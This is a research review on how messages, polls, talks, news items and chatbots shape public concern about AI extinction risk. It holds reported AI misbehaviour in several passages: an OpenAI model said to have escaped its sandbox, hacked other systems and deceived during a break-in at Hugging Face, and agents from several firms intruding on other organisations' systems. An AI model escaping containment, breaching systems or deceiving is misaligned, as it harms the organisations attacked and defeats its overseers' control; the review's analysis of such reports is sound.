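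The public's median forecast was that AI would manage three-hour tasks at that success rate by the end of 2026, up from an hour and a half in April. The two answers imply that the length of these tasks would double in eight months and then take more than ten years to grow from three hours to eight. The medians come from separate questions and may not describe any one person's view, but they suggest that people have no clear timeline in mind. A person can tell a pollster that general intelligence is two years away and still be surprised to hear that software might soon do a full day's work unaided, so a near date can still be news to them.

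### Too little to read?

The brevity of the texts doesn't fully explain why the date made so little difference. The same texts raised concern when Menon and Zhang pooled the results, and Hoes and Gilardi's five headlines, which were also brief, changed ratings of AI's capability for existential harm. Repeated forecasts from many sources might still eventually convince people in a way that one short text can't, but UC Merced notes that the survey couldn't track how individuals' views changed over time.

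The timing of the experiment may matter more. In March 2024, readers had to believe that AI would transform most professions within about two years. A new experiment would need later dates, and the effect could be larger or smaller. People who have watched AI improve since then may find a two-year forecast easier to believe, but if such forecasts become familiar, another one may have even less effect.

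### Putting a date on extinction

The analogy between job loss and extinction is weakest on policy. A government can start retraining workers or paying a basic income after jobs have begun to disappear, so a supporter of those policies has no strong reason to care whether that happens in 2030 or 2060. Extinction can only be prevented beforehand, so the time left matters more. Age also matters differently, since someone who is 60 today will have no job to lose in 2060 but may have grandchildren alive then.

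People who have studied extinction risk closely also disagree about timing. In the Forecasting Research Institute's long debate, the sceptics mainly expected an AI catastrophe to take much longer than the concerned group expected. Evidence that convinced them it would come much sooner could change their views considerably, but simply being told so probably wouldn't.

To test this with the public, researchers could give people the same account of an AI catastrophe dated 2030, 2050 or 2100, or with no date. In one study, Hoes and Gilardi asked how likely a catastrophe was within ten years. If the new experiment used that question, readers of the 2030 version might give a higher answer only because they now expected the same disaster sooner. Questions about worry and policy support would avoid this problem, and asking readers when they expect a catastrophe would show whether they had accepted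 the forecast. Detecting a difference of 0.10 standard deviations between two of the dates would take about 1,570 people per version, more than twice as many as Menon and Zhang had in each group.

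## Do warnings from experts and company insiders persuade, or does a real incident do more?

An account of something AI has already done may persuade people more than a warning about what it might do, but the only direct comparison comes from two small rounds of focus groups. Experiments on climate change show that telling people scientists agree corrects their beliefs about scientific opinion but changes little else. This approach is harder to apply to AI, because experts disagree about the chance of extinction and many give a lower figure than the public does. Insiders' warnings didn't reach a huge audience until September 2026, and the few poll questions that can be compared over time don't clearly show what effect they had.

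### From "scientists agree" to support for action

In 2015, the psychologist Sander van der Linden and colleagues proposed the gateway belief model, which treats perceived scientific agreement as the gateway to people's other views on climate change. Most people can't check the evidence themselves, so they rely on what they think scientists believe, and they usually underestimate how much scientists agree. According to the model, when people learn the true level of agreement, they correct their estimate, which makes them surer that climate change is real and caused by humans, and more worried about it. These changes then increase their support for action.

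The best international test is *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024), by Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues. They randomly assigned 10,527 people to a control group or one of two messages. The classic message said that 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening. The other added that 88% agree it is a crisis.

The classic message substantially corrected people's estimates of scientific agreement (d = 0.47). Its effects on beliefs about climate change were much smaller, at 0.06 to 0.10, and its effect on worry was 0.05, with a 95% range that just included zero. It didn't directly increase support for public action. Adding the word "crisis" made no difference. The messages worked better on people whose initial idea of the consensus was less accurate, including people on the political right and those who trusted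 climate scientists less.

Van Stekelenburg and colleagues found a similar drop in a 2022 meta-analysis of 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccination. The average effect was 0.55 on perceived agreement and 0.12, about a fifth as large, on belief in the facts themselves.

By the time a message reaches policy support, the expected effect is tiny. Suppose the message raises worry by 0.05 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of worry adds 0.4 to support (an invented figure):

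0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02

An experiment would need about 39,000 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small, and the 27-country test had roughly 3,500. Its result on policy therefore doesn't refute the model, but such a small effect would be of little use to a campaigner unless the message reached a great many people, or the same people many times.

It's also unclear whether people come to believe something because they think experts agree on it. In a 2018 study that questioned the same people repeatedly, Kerr and Wilson found that perceptions of the scientific consensus didn't predict later beliefs about climate change. People who already accept climate change may assume that scientists agree with them.

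### What can a truthful message say about AI?

The message "97% of climate scientists agree" describes agreement about a fact, but AI researchers have no comparable agreement about extinction. In the large survey of AI authors described earlier, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

A campaigner could truthfully report this disagreement in several ways:

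- The typical AI researcher puts the risk at around 5%.
- More than a third of AI researchers put the risk at 10% or more.
- Researchers' estimates range from almost zero to near certainty.

The 5% figure might reassure someone who expected worse, while "more than a third" sounds like a warning from a large group. The range could lead people to conclude that nobody knows, which some will find frightening and others will take as a reason to ignore the subject. No published experiment appears to have compared these versions.

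The 2023 extinction statement comes closer to a consensus message because its signatories could agree that the risk should be a priority without agreeing on how likely it is. But readers can't tell from a few hundred famous names how many researchers would have refused to sign, whereas they can work out from the 97% figure what share of climate scientists disagree.

The gateway model also assumes that the public underestimates experts' concern, but on AI the public may be more concerned than the experts. The median American in the 2023 Rethink Priorities poll gave extinction a 15% chance by 2100, and the median starting estimate in the AI Impacts polls was 11%, both well above the typical expert's 5%. Hearing what the typical expert thinks could therefore lead people to lower their estimates.

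### From 11% to 9%

Anchoring is the tendency of a number to pull people's estimates toward it, even when the number carries no information. In a 1974 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of UN members were African countries. The median guess was 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65.

A simple way to model the pull is to treat a reader's new estimate as a weighted average of the old one and the number in the message. If w is the weight on the message:

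new estimate = (1 − w) × old estimate + w × stated number

Take a reader who starts at 11%, hears that experts say 5%, and gives the message a weight of 0.3 (an invented value):

0.7 × 11% + 0.3 × 5% = 9.2%

The warning has lowered the estimate by 1.8 points. A reader who started at 1% would rise to 2.2%, and one who started at 60% would fall to 43.5%. Readers who start high can move by many more points, so they have the most effect on the average. The average starting estimate in the AI Impacts polls was 24%, so if everybody responded this way, the average would change by 0.3 × (5 − 24), a fall of 5.7 points.

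Anchoring could thus help explain why the argument from expert opinion came last in those polls, if that ranking wasn't just luck.

People who move their estimates toward the experts' 5% may be biased by seeing the number, or they may reasonably defer to people they think know more. The shift would look the same either way. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving some people the 5% as an expert estimate and others the same number from an obviously irrelevant source. If both groups moved equally, the experts' authority would have added nothing to the effect of seeing the number.

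People can also lower their estimate of the risk and become more worried. Someone who said 11% without much thought, assuming that serious scientists dismissed the idea, might be alarmed to learn that the typical AI researcher says 5%. Few people would board a plane with a 5% chance of crashing. An experiment that measured only probability estimates would count this person as reassured.

### Agreement about beneficial AI

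*How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026, *Science Communication*) reports two preregistered experiments, based on the gateway belief model, in which favourable messages about scientific consensus increased support for socially beneficial AI. The paper also examines whether the effect depends on collective scientific efficacy, roughly people's confidence in what scientists can achieve together.

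Neither experiment tested fear of AI, and it would be a stretch to assume the effect carries over to extinction warnings. A scientist who endorses a beneficial use of AI is asking people to approve of something attractive, while one who warns about extinction is asking them to accept bad news and often restrictions. Confidence in scientists could even make a warning less persuasive, if people expect scientists to solve the problem.

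### Three executives and a break-in

The comparison that favours a real incident comes from Engagious, which ran the dial tests described earlier with conservative and liberal men and women. It ran the first round on 28 and 29 July 2026 and the second on 13 and 20 August.

The first script argued for worrying about catastrophe by citing warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, on the reasoning that people who run AI companies should know the risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. The second script replaced these warnings with the story of OpenAI agents breaking into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

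Engagious says that in the incident an OpenAI model escaped its "sandbox", an isolated test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception. The firm reports that the story had a "sizable persuasive effect" but gives no number.

Participants in July saw catastrophe as conjecture, but those in August found it plausible. Most hadn't heard of the break-in before, and many were horrified.

This doesn't clearly show that the incident was more persuasive, because too much else changed between the rounds. The August script also acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction and Hollywood, which may have disarmed sceptics by raising their objection first. Participants responded with references to *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The firm had also replaced a weak argument, that AI makes people dumber, with a more popular one, that AI is dehumanising. More details of the break-in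 had become public by the second round. If different people attended that round, the August groups may have been easier to persuade.

News coverage is probably the least troubling of these explanations, since most participants learned of the break-in during the session. The change in participants is more serious because, with four types of group and two dates per round, a few talkative people could have altered the tone of a whole session.

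Still, there are good reasons to expect an incident to help. People can judge a documented break-in for themselves, without having to trust the speaker as they would with a warning. Those who can't imagine AI agents acting against their makers' wishes have also now heard of some that did. The informed sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's debate had said that evidence of dangerous capabilities would raise their estimates. But while the break-in is evidence that developers can lose control of AI systems, it is only indirect evidence that such a loss would lead to extinction.

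A proper test would randomly assign people to versions of the script that include the executives' warnings, the break-in, both or neither, with everything else unchanged. Detecting a difference of 0.15 standard deviations between two versions would take about 700 people in each. Researchers would need more people to find out whether the difference is larger among conservatives, which is the part of the Engagious result of most interest to campaigners.

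Another finding from July was that participants backed all six proposed policies, including government testing of AI systems and a way to switch them off in a crisis, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives were warier of "more regulation" as a general idea than of specific measures. A campaign might win these audiences' support for a safety rule without first convincing them that AI could end humanity.

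### The warnings of September 2026

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 with a seven-post thread accusing both companies of acting irresponsibly. In *I Agree With Jacob*, paddo (2026) put the thread at 169 million views within days, 28 times as many as an earlier well-known resignation from OpenAI. (Views count each time a post appears on a screen, so fewer people than that saw it.) The head of Anthropic's alignment work, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend, then put the chance of extinction within about a decade above 10%. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, and called on leading companies to slow down together. Musk and Altman supported the call.

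Coxon had given up a job to make the accusation, and colleagues backed it publicly, neither of which was true of earlier warnings. If insiders' warnings can change public opinion at all, these had a good chance of doing so.

From 13 to 15 September, the polling firm Public First surveyed 2,064 US adults for Politico. According to Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) reports that another 22% saw a very small risk or none. At the end of the month, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

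News reports described public concern as rising as well as high. On 15 September, Brumfiel (2026) wrote in *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat* that fears of AI wiping out humanity were surging. Checking that claim requires results from the same question asked before the warnings, and neither the 63% nor the 73% comes with an earlier figure.

Comparing polls that ask different questions can produce very different trends. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites a Yahoo News and YouGov survey from October 2025 in which 53% thought AI somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026, only 27% called extinction from AI likely (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Politico's 63% would be a rise of 10 points from the first survey, but 36 from the second.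 The two earlier surveys also differ by 26 points, and the lower figure came later, which doesn't fit steadily growing fear. Much of that gap probably comes from the wording. "Moderate risk" is a weaker claim than "likely", and a person can believe that AI could destroy humanity without expecting it to.

Questions about the pace of AI vary in the same way. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five differently worded national polls from 2026, in which between 55% and 77% of respondents said AI was moving too fast or should slow down.

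### The same questions over time

YouGov has repeatedly asked about concern that AI could cause the end of the human race since 2023. Concern fell from 46% in spring 2023 to 43% that November, according to YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023). It was 36% in a late 2024 survey that MarketingProfs reported. YouGov then recorded an increase between March and June 2025.

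The latest comparison, YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, found that concern among liberals rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while concern among conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. The 19-point rise is too large to be chance in a poll of ordinary size, but it took place over three years, and concern was already climbing more than a year before Coxon resigned.

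Quinnipiac asked its question about daily life much closer in time to the warnings. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that in March, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up 11 points from April 2025. In late September the figure was 53%. Assuming each poll had about 1,000 respondents, chance alone could produce a difference of 4.4 points, so the true change could be anywhere from a fall of about 6 points to a rise of about 2.

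The result is evidence that attitudes toward AI did not become much more negative overall in September. It is weaker evidence about fear of extinction, because a person may become more afraid of a future catastrophe and still find a chatbot useful at work.

Several other measures show how opinion was changing before the warnings. Pew Research Center (2026) found that the share of adults more concerned than excited about AI in daily life changed little between June 2025 and June 2026. But Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) shows a marked rise in anger by August 2026.

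| Repeated question | Earlier | Later | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned that AI will end the human race, liberals (YouGov) | 42%, 2023 | 61%, 2026 | Three years apart |
| The same, conservatives (YouGov) | 45%, 2023 | 44%, 2026 | Three years apart |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac University) | 55%, March 2026 | 53%, September 2026 | Before and after the warnings |
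| More concerned than excited (Pew Research Center) | 50%, June 2025 | 52%, June 2026 | Both before |
| Angry about AI (Rutgers University) | 19%, late 2024 | 30%, August 2026 | Both before |

Marketplace's *Americans increasingly fear AI, new survey finds* (2026) reported on 20 October that AI had entered the top ten in Chapman University's annual survey of American fears for the first time. Chapman collected the answers in the spring, so the result can't be a consequence of September, even though the report came out afterwards.

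Even if concern jumped suddenly on an identical poll question, the result couldn't show whether the warnings or the incidents did more, because the two came at the same time. Hendrix notes that AI agents operated by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all intruded on other organisations' systems in the preceding months, and President Trump was publicly rejecting a slowdown. In Quinnipiac's poll, 52% of respondents were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous agents doing so.

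Politics is another possible cause, since Trump's dismissal of the risk may have discouraged conservatives from worrying and encouraged liberals to do so. The split in the YouGov figures resembles the one in the first Engagious round, where the executives' warnings convinced liberals more than conservatives, but a reaction to Trump could explain the YouGov split equally well. The gap was smaller on Politico's question, with 70% of Kamala Harris's voters and 60% of Trump's seeing at least a moderate risk.

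National polls are also poor at detecting the effect of a message. Suppose the warnings reached 40% of adults and made an extra 10% of those people concerned, a larger effect than most in the experiments. The national figure would rise by 0.4 × 10 = 4 points, which two polls of 1,000 people each could easily miss.

Any poll that happened to be under way on 8 September would allow a better comparison, because people who answered just before the thread appeared could be compared with people who answered just after, and opinion has less time to change for other reasons within a few days. The pollster would still have to check that the two groups were similar, because people who answer a survey immediately often differ from those who need reminding.

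### Can a warning also be an advertisement?

Critics suspect that all warnings from inside the industry make the product sound impressive. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that a message can be both alarm and advertising. OpenAI and Anthropic hope to sell shares to the public at enormous valuations, and investors need to believe that the technology is extraordinarily powerful. A warning that it could wipe out civilisation suggests that it is also capable of routine office work.

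Coxon wrote that the warning was "not a marketing stunt". Serazio, a communication professor, answers that it can help sell AI whether or not anyone intends it to, though he doesn't claim that the danger is false or that the speakers are lying. As evidence, he points out that hundreds of billions of dollars of investment followed the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause. But the sequence of events alone can't show that the warnings attracted the money, which may have come because the products improved and sold.

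For persuasion, what matters is whether the audience suspects a sales pitch. Return to the reader who puts the risk at 11%, which corresponds to odds of 0.11 / 0.89, or 0.124. If the reader thinks an executive would be three times as likely to issue a warning when the danger is real as when it isn't, the odds triple:

0.124 × 3 = 0.37

Odds of 0.37 equal a probability of 0.37 / 1.37, or 27%. But if the reader thinks the executive would issue the same warning either way, to impress investors, then even a sincere warning gives the reader no evidence. The odds are multiplied by 1 and the estimate stays at 11%.

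In the Politico poll, about half of Americans thought AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity really believe it, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. But people may distrust a company and still believe it when it says its own product is dangerous, since companies don't usually volunteer such things. The marketing explanation weakens the warnings because it makes them look like boasts about the product rather than admissions.

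A resignation is harder to dismiss than a chief executive's essay, and a break-in that has already happened is harder still. This might partly explain why the Hugging Face story did better with conservatives than the three executives did. Researchers could test this by attributing the same warning to a chief executive, a former employee or a university scientist, then asking people about both the risk and the product. If the chief executive's version made people more willing to buy or invest in AI without making them more worried, that would strongly support Serazio's argument.

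## Do articles, videos, talks and chatbot conversations move people further?

News items and live talks may move people further than short written arguments do. After a single article or video, or an event lasting about an hour, people's average estimate of the risk from AI rose by 6 or 7 percentage points, compared with about one point in the AI Impacts polls. But the surveys that found the larger increases had no control groups, and the people who ran them wanted concern to rise. In more rigorous research, though on political questions, a chatbot conversation persuaded people about as well as a short video.

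### Ten news items in December 2022

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit that tries to raise public awareness of threats to humanity, began its surveys in December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release. *Paper Summary* (Otto, 2023) describes how Alexia Georgiadis surveyed 500 people for the group through Prolific, 50 for each of ten news items. The seven English items were four articles, from CNBC, Salon, Vox and the Washington Post, and three videos, one featuring Elon Musk, one featuring the YouTuber PewDiePie and one a CNN segment on Stephen Hawking. The other three items were articles from the Dutch newspapers AD and Trouw.

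Both before and after, participants listed three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years, starting with the most probable, and estimated the probability that AI would do so. Georgiadis counted a participant's awareness as raised if AI appeared only in the second list or ranked higher there than in the first. "Robots" and "computers" counted as AI, but "technology" didn't.

By this rule, awareness rose in 40% of participants on average, with a range of 26% to 64% depending on the item. The average probability rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

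The rule for the probability question counted increases but treated decreases as "no effect". Under the same rule, the main AI Impacts poll would have shown raised awareness in the 20% of people who raised their estimates and no effect in the 15% who lowered them. The lists are less vulnerable to this problem because few people could move AI down. According to Rethink Priorities, only about 7% of the American participants and 11% of the Dutch had named AI at the start.

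The lists have a different weakness: the survey had already asked participants about extinction caused by AI before they wrote the second one, so some would have added AI without seeing any news item. Two British polls give a rough idea of the size of this effect. In 2024, 9% of people named AI when Rethink Priorities asked them to list causes of extinction from memory, while about 17% chose it in a YouGov poll that offered it as an option. If a reminder adds only about 8 points, most of the 40% probably did respond to the news items.

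Their answers may have reflected what came to mind more than what they believed. A commenter on the Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* pointed out that people can rank AI among their top three while holding very different views of how likely extinction is. The Observatory replied that asking for probabilities is worse, because many people give a number, sometimes a high one, without seeing any existential risk from AI.

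Videos raised awareness by an average of 4.8 percentage points more than articles did. Part of that gap may be a difference between countries, since all the videos were in English and three of the seven articles were in Dutch. The CNN segment did especially well, and one reader credited Hawking's reputation. Another replied that most of the segment is an interview with the author James Barrat, and that CNBC's article about Hawking had produced unremarkable results. One segment with 50 viewers is too little evidence to settle the disagreement. A figure of 40% from 50 people has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, so much of the ranking could be luck, although chance alone would rarely produce a gap as wide as 26% to 64%.

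### Seven more items in April 2023

The Existential Risk Observatory repeated the exercise four months later with 350 Americans and seven new items, and added a question about concern on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Item | Awareness raised | Rise in average probability | Rise in average concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist, on stopping AI from going rogue | 52% | about 8 points | 1.5 |
| CNN, interview with Stuart Russell | 48% | 9 points | 1.5 |
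| CNBC, interview with Gary Marcus | 48% | 9 points | 1.3 |
| Time, article by Eliezer Yudkowsky | 48% | 11 points | 1.3 |
| Time, article by Otto Barten and Roman Yampolskiy | not stated | about 4 points | 1.3 |
| Fox News, article on an AI "godfather" | about 30% | about 4 points | 0.9 |
| Fox News, video on the White House's response | about 30% | about 8 points | 0.7 |

The Observatory suggests that trusted outlets have more effect. More than 80% of participants had some trust in The Economist, CNN, CNBC and Time, compared with about 58% for Fox News. But the outlets carried different content, and a video about the White House's response to concerns makes a weaker case for alarm than Yudkowsky's demand to shut AI down. Even the two Time articles differed by 7 points. The Observatory published this result although it was unflattering to an article by Barten, its director. Putting the same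 text under several mastheads would show how much trust in the outlet matters.

The Existential Risk Observatory's *Unveiling the American Public Opinion on AI Moratorium* reports that support for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4 also rose, from 24% to 39%. When a reader questioned the sample of 300, the Observatory answered that a small sample is enough to detect a large change. That is right about chance, but the study had no control group, so even a much larger sample would not have ruled out other causes.

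Anyone who repeated these surveys now would be surveying a public more aware of the risk. The Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports that the share of Americans who name AI unprompted was 7% in December 2022, 24% in December 2025 and 34% later in 2026, with about 300 Prolific members in each recent survey. The Observatory calls the method rough and doesn't consider the 34% very meaningful by itself. The increase is more informative than the level because the question stayed the same. With awareness higher, fewer people would first learn of the risk from a news item.

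### "More concerned" than what?

Wilson's pilot, in which 79% reported increased concern, had 100 participants. Of these, 80 came from Prolific and 20 were friends and family, whom Wilson thanks for listening even if they were "just too polite to tell me to stop". Each person read one of four texts:

- a summary of experts' warnings
- an explanation of how AI systems can pursue goals too literally and seek resources along the way
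- an analogy in which an eight-year-old heir has to hire an adult to run a trillion-dollar company
- a story in which people gradually lose control to AI.

Wilson asked only afterwards how the text had affected people, which is a much harder question than it looks. Write Y₁ for a person's concern after reading and Y₀ for what it would have been without the text. The effect of the text is:

effect = Y₁ − Y₀

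To answer correctly, people have to know their present opinion, imagine the opinion they would have had without the text, and subtract one from the other. Many instead report only their present opinion, Y₁. The text has no effect on someone whose concern would be 8 out of 10 with or without it, but that person may still choose "more concerned" because it is the closest answer to "I'm worried about AI".

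Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, tested how wrong people are when asked whether information changed their attitudes. In one experiment, people read about Tony Cornish, a Republican state legislator in Minnesota whom a colleague had accused of sexual harassment. When asked whether the accusation made them less likely to support Cornish, 87% of Democrats said yes, while most Republicans said it made no difference. Other participants were randomly assigned to read about Cornish with or without the accusation, and rated their support on a seven-point scale. The accusation had almost no effect on Democrats, who presumably weren't going to vote for Cornish anyway, but it lowered support among Republicans by two points.

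Letting people state their opinion first helped somewhat, reducing the share who then reported any change by 10 percentage points. Graham and Coppock recommend asking people for their present opinion, then asking what it would have been without the information. SurveyMonkey's *How to ask about attitude change* describes a test of this method during the pandemic. It found that 17% of people had become more concerned about COVID, compared with 39% when people were asked directly about change. This method is better, but it still relies on people's guesses about a hypothetical opinion.

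Wilson's 79% therefore can't be compared with the 20% of people who raised their risk estimates in the main AI Impacts poll. The texts, outcomes and kind of question all differed, and the difference in question alone could produce a large gap.

Wilson also reports a "moderate impact" on concern, based on an effect size called Cohen's f of 0.228. This statistic measures how much the four texts differed from each other, not how much reading any of them changed people. If all four had terrified everyone equally, f would be zero. It can be calculated from the test that compares the groups (F = 1.67, with four groups and 100 people):

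f = √(1.67 × 3 / 96) ≈ 0.228

The story about gradual loss of control scored highest (1.88, against 1.24 for the text on literal goals), but Wilson acknowledges that the differences were not statistically significant. In a sample this small, chance would typically produce an effect size (f) of about 0.18 even if all the texts had the same effect.

### An evening at Harvard

Kestin and Soares measured people's estimates of the risk before and after their event on 11 March 2026, asking them to assume that AI companies would carry on largely unimpeded. Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. A 35-minute conversation with Kestin and 13 minutes of audience questions followed.

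Among the 89 people with matched answers, the median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, while the average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median jumped because people chose one of seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares replaced each range with its midpoint. The 40–60% range became 50% and the 60–80% range became 70%, so the median couldn't fall between those two values.

The median of 89 answers is the 45th in order. Suppose 44 people had started at 60% or higher, and one more then moved from 59% to 61%. Because the answers are grouped into 20-point ranges, the median would rise by 20 points, while the average would rise by 20 / 89, or 0.2 points. The average is the better summary here. Most of the audience (61%) stayed in the same range.

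Newcomers moved the most.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

This pattern makes sense, because people who already know an argument have less to learn from hearing it again. Kestin and Soares also suggest that experts may have been better able to weigh the objections Kestin raised, such as the possibility that models trained on human writing are easier to align with human values. But only two people in the expert row lowered their estimates.

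The familiarity measure is also flawed. Participants reported their familiarity only after the event, when those whose views had just changed may have concluded that they had known very little beforehand. That could create some of the pattern, and asking the question in the first survey would have prevented this problem.

Soares was both the speaker and an author of the paper, and Kestin was both the moderator and the other author. That doesn't make the counts wrong, but it matters for how the paper interprets them. It gives a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 in favour of an upward shift, which comes from the 29 people who moved up and the 6 who moved down:

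(29/35)²⁹ × (6/35)⁶ / (1/2)³⁵ ≈ 3,700

The ratio compares the observed split with coin flips, and it is strong evidence that the upward movement wasn't random. It can't show whether the arguments convinced people or whether they felt they ought to go along with the speaker, because either would produce a split of 29 to 6. Kestin and Soares also point out that people who raised their estimates tended to become more confident, and take this as a sign of real changes in belief. But spending an hour in a sympathetic audience might also have made people more confident.

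Dropout probably inflated the result a little. Forty people answered only the first survey, and some may have left unimpressed. If none of the 40 changed their estimates, the average rise for everyone who started would be 6.4 × 89 / 129, or 4.4 points, still well above zero. Attendees also chose to come, and their estimates already averaged 50% before the talk, so the survey shows little about how the talk would affect people who did not want to hear it.

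### Do people give the answers researchers want?

Demand effects are the usual reason for distrusting a before-and-after survey. In online experiments, they turn out to be hard to produce even on purpose. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five well-known political science experiments with more than 12,000 people and randomly told some of them what the researchers expected to find. They then compared the effect of the original message among people who knew the hypothesis with its effect among people who didn't:

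demand effect = (message − control, hypothesis revealed) − (message − control, hypothesis hidden)

The difference was indistinguishable from zero. Some participants were also offered 25 cents to answer as the researchers hoped, and even that had no consistent effect. A review by three economists, de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, likewise concludes that the potential impact is limited and that good design normally deals with it. (This is a different Wilson.)

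*Hey participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention*, a 2019 blog post, raises a less comforting explanation, which is that participants in online surveys may fail to please researchers because they barely read the questions. Mummolo and Peterson's own checks fit this. About a third of uninformed participants could pick the right hypothesis from a list, and in the first two surveys, spelling it out raised that share by only 10 to 22 percentage points. Suppose it rose by 15 points and each newly informed person shifted their answer by 0.3 standard deviations (an invented figure). The average would move by:

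0.15 × 0.3 = 0.045

Even a simple comparison of two groups would need about 7,800 people in each to detect that reliably.

The explanation hardly matters for the average result of an online experiment, because inattentive people don't distort it by trying to help the researchers. It matters a great deal for the Harvard event, where an attentive audience answered in the same room as the speaker. Mummolo and Peterson note that demand effects in laboratories come mainly from personal contact with the researchers, which online surveys lack. The Observatory's surveys fall in between. They were online and impersonal, but they asked about extinction from AI both before and after a video on the subject, so participants could easily guess what was being tested.

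Simply asking a question twice can also change the answer. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston found little sign of this in 2021 and recommended that researchers ask questions both before and after a message whenever possible. *Repeated Measure Designs in Survey Experiments* objects that their conclusion rests on six experiments, all with convenience samples of fairly experienced survey-takers. Those experiments also had comparison groups, which the Harvard and Observatory surveys lacked.

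About 45 people read AI Impacts' text about music and answered the extinction question twice without reading any case for extinction. Their estimates rose less than those of most other groups. The evidence is thin because the group was so small, but it gives no reason to think that answering the question twice would by itself add 6 or 7 points online.

An event organiser could easily avoid surveying anyone twice by giving a random half of the audience the survey before the talk and the other half the same survey afterwards. The difference between the halves would estimate the change, provided few people left early. Social pressure would remain, but the organiser could gauge it by telling some people that estimates usually rise after such talks and others that they usually fall, as long as both statements had some basis in fact, and comparing the two groups' answers.

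### Talking it over with a chatbot

Unlike an article, a chatbot can reply to a particular person's doubts. Campaigners have built one that argues AI could kill everyone and invites users to raise objections. The only outcome data are user ratings on a scale that ends at "completely changed my mind". These have the same defect as Wilson's question, and they come only from users who chose to give a rating. One user gave a zero and explained that they had already been convinced. Another caught the chatbot citing a survey figure that didn't exist and giving broken links. Its makers replied that such errors were rare and that most conversations were about arguments rather than statistics.

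In June 2023, Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano ran an experiment that comes closer to a proper test, but it tested whether using AI calms or alarms people, since the chatbots weren't arguing for anything. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*, they randomly assigned some of 402 Americans to spend at least ten minutes with ChatGPT, Replika or Anima before a survey about AI and doom, while the others went straight to the survey. Most participants disagreed with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world". Hedrih's article gives only the combined results for both groups, so readers can't tell from it whether the conversation made any difference. The answers also predate three years of change in public opinion, although the headline presents them as current.

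The best evidence on deliberate persuasion comes from politics. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned about 5,200 people to watch an unrelated video, watch a three-minute video of a teacher arguing that undocumented immigrants should qualify for lower college fees, or have a text conversation with a chatbot that made the same case. The chatbot presented itself as an AI in one condition and as a human in another. The researchers told it to listen, show compassion and anticipate objections. A typical participant in these conversations typed about 100 words and received about 260.

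On a five-point scale, the chatbots raised support by 0.36 points and the teacher's video by 0.35. A little over half of each effect remained five weeks later. Whether the chatbot claimed to be human made no detectable difference. In a second experiment on three issues, real campaign advertisements lasting 30 to 60 seconds did slightly better than a newer chatbot on the five-point scale, but they did not win over a larger share of people.

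Conversation seems to persuade people more than plain text does. In a much larger British study from 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues found that chatbots were roughly 40 to 50% more persuasive in conversation than when they delivered a single written message. The techniques that made them more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate, which would be a serious drawback for a campaign whose credibility depends on its facts.

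The chatbots' effect of 0.36 points is 9% of the scale, slightly more than the 7% by which extinction headlines changed ratings of AI's capability in Hoes and Gilardi's first study. But opinions about college fees may be easier or harder to change than opinions about human extinction, and no study appears to have randomly assigned people to a chatbot, a video or a text making the same case about AI risk.

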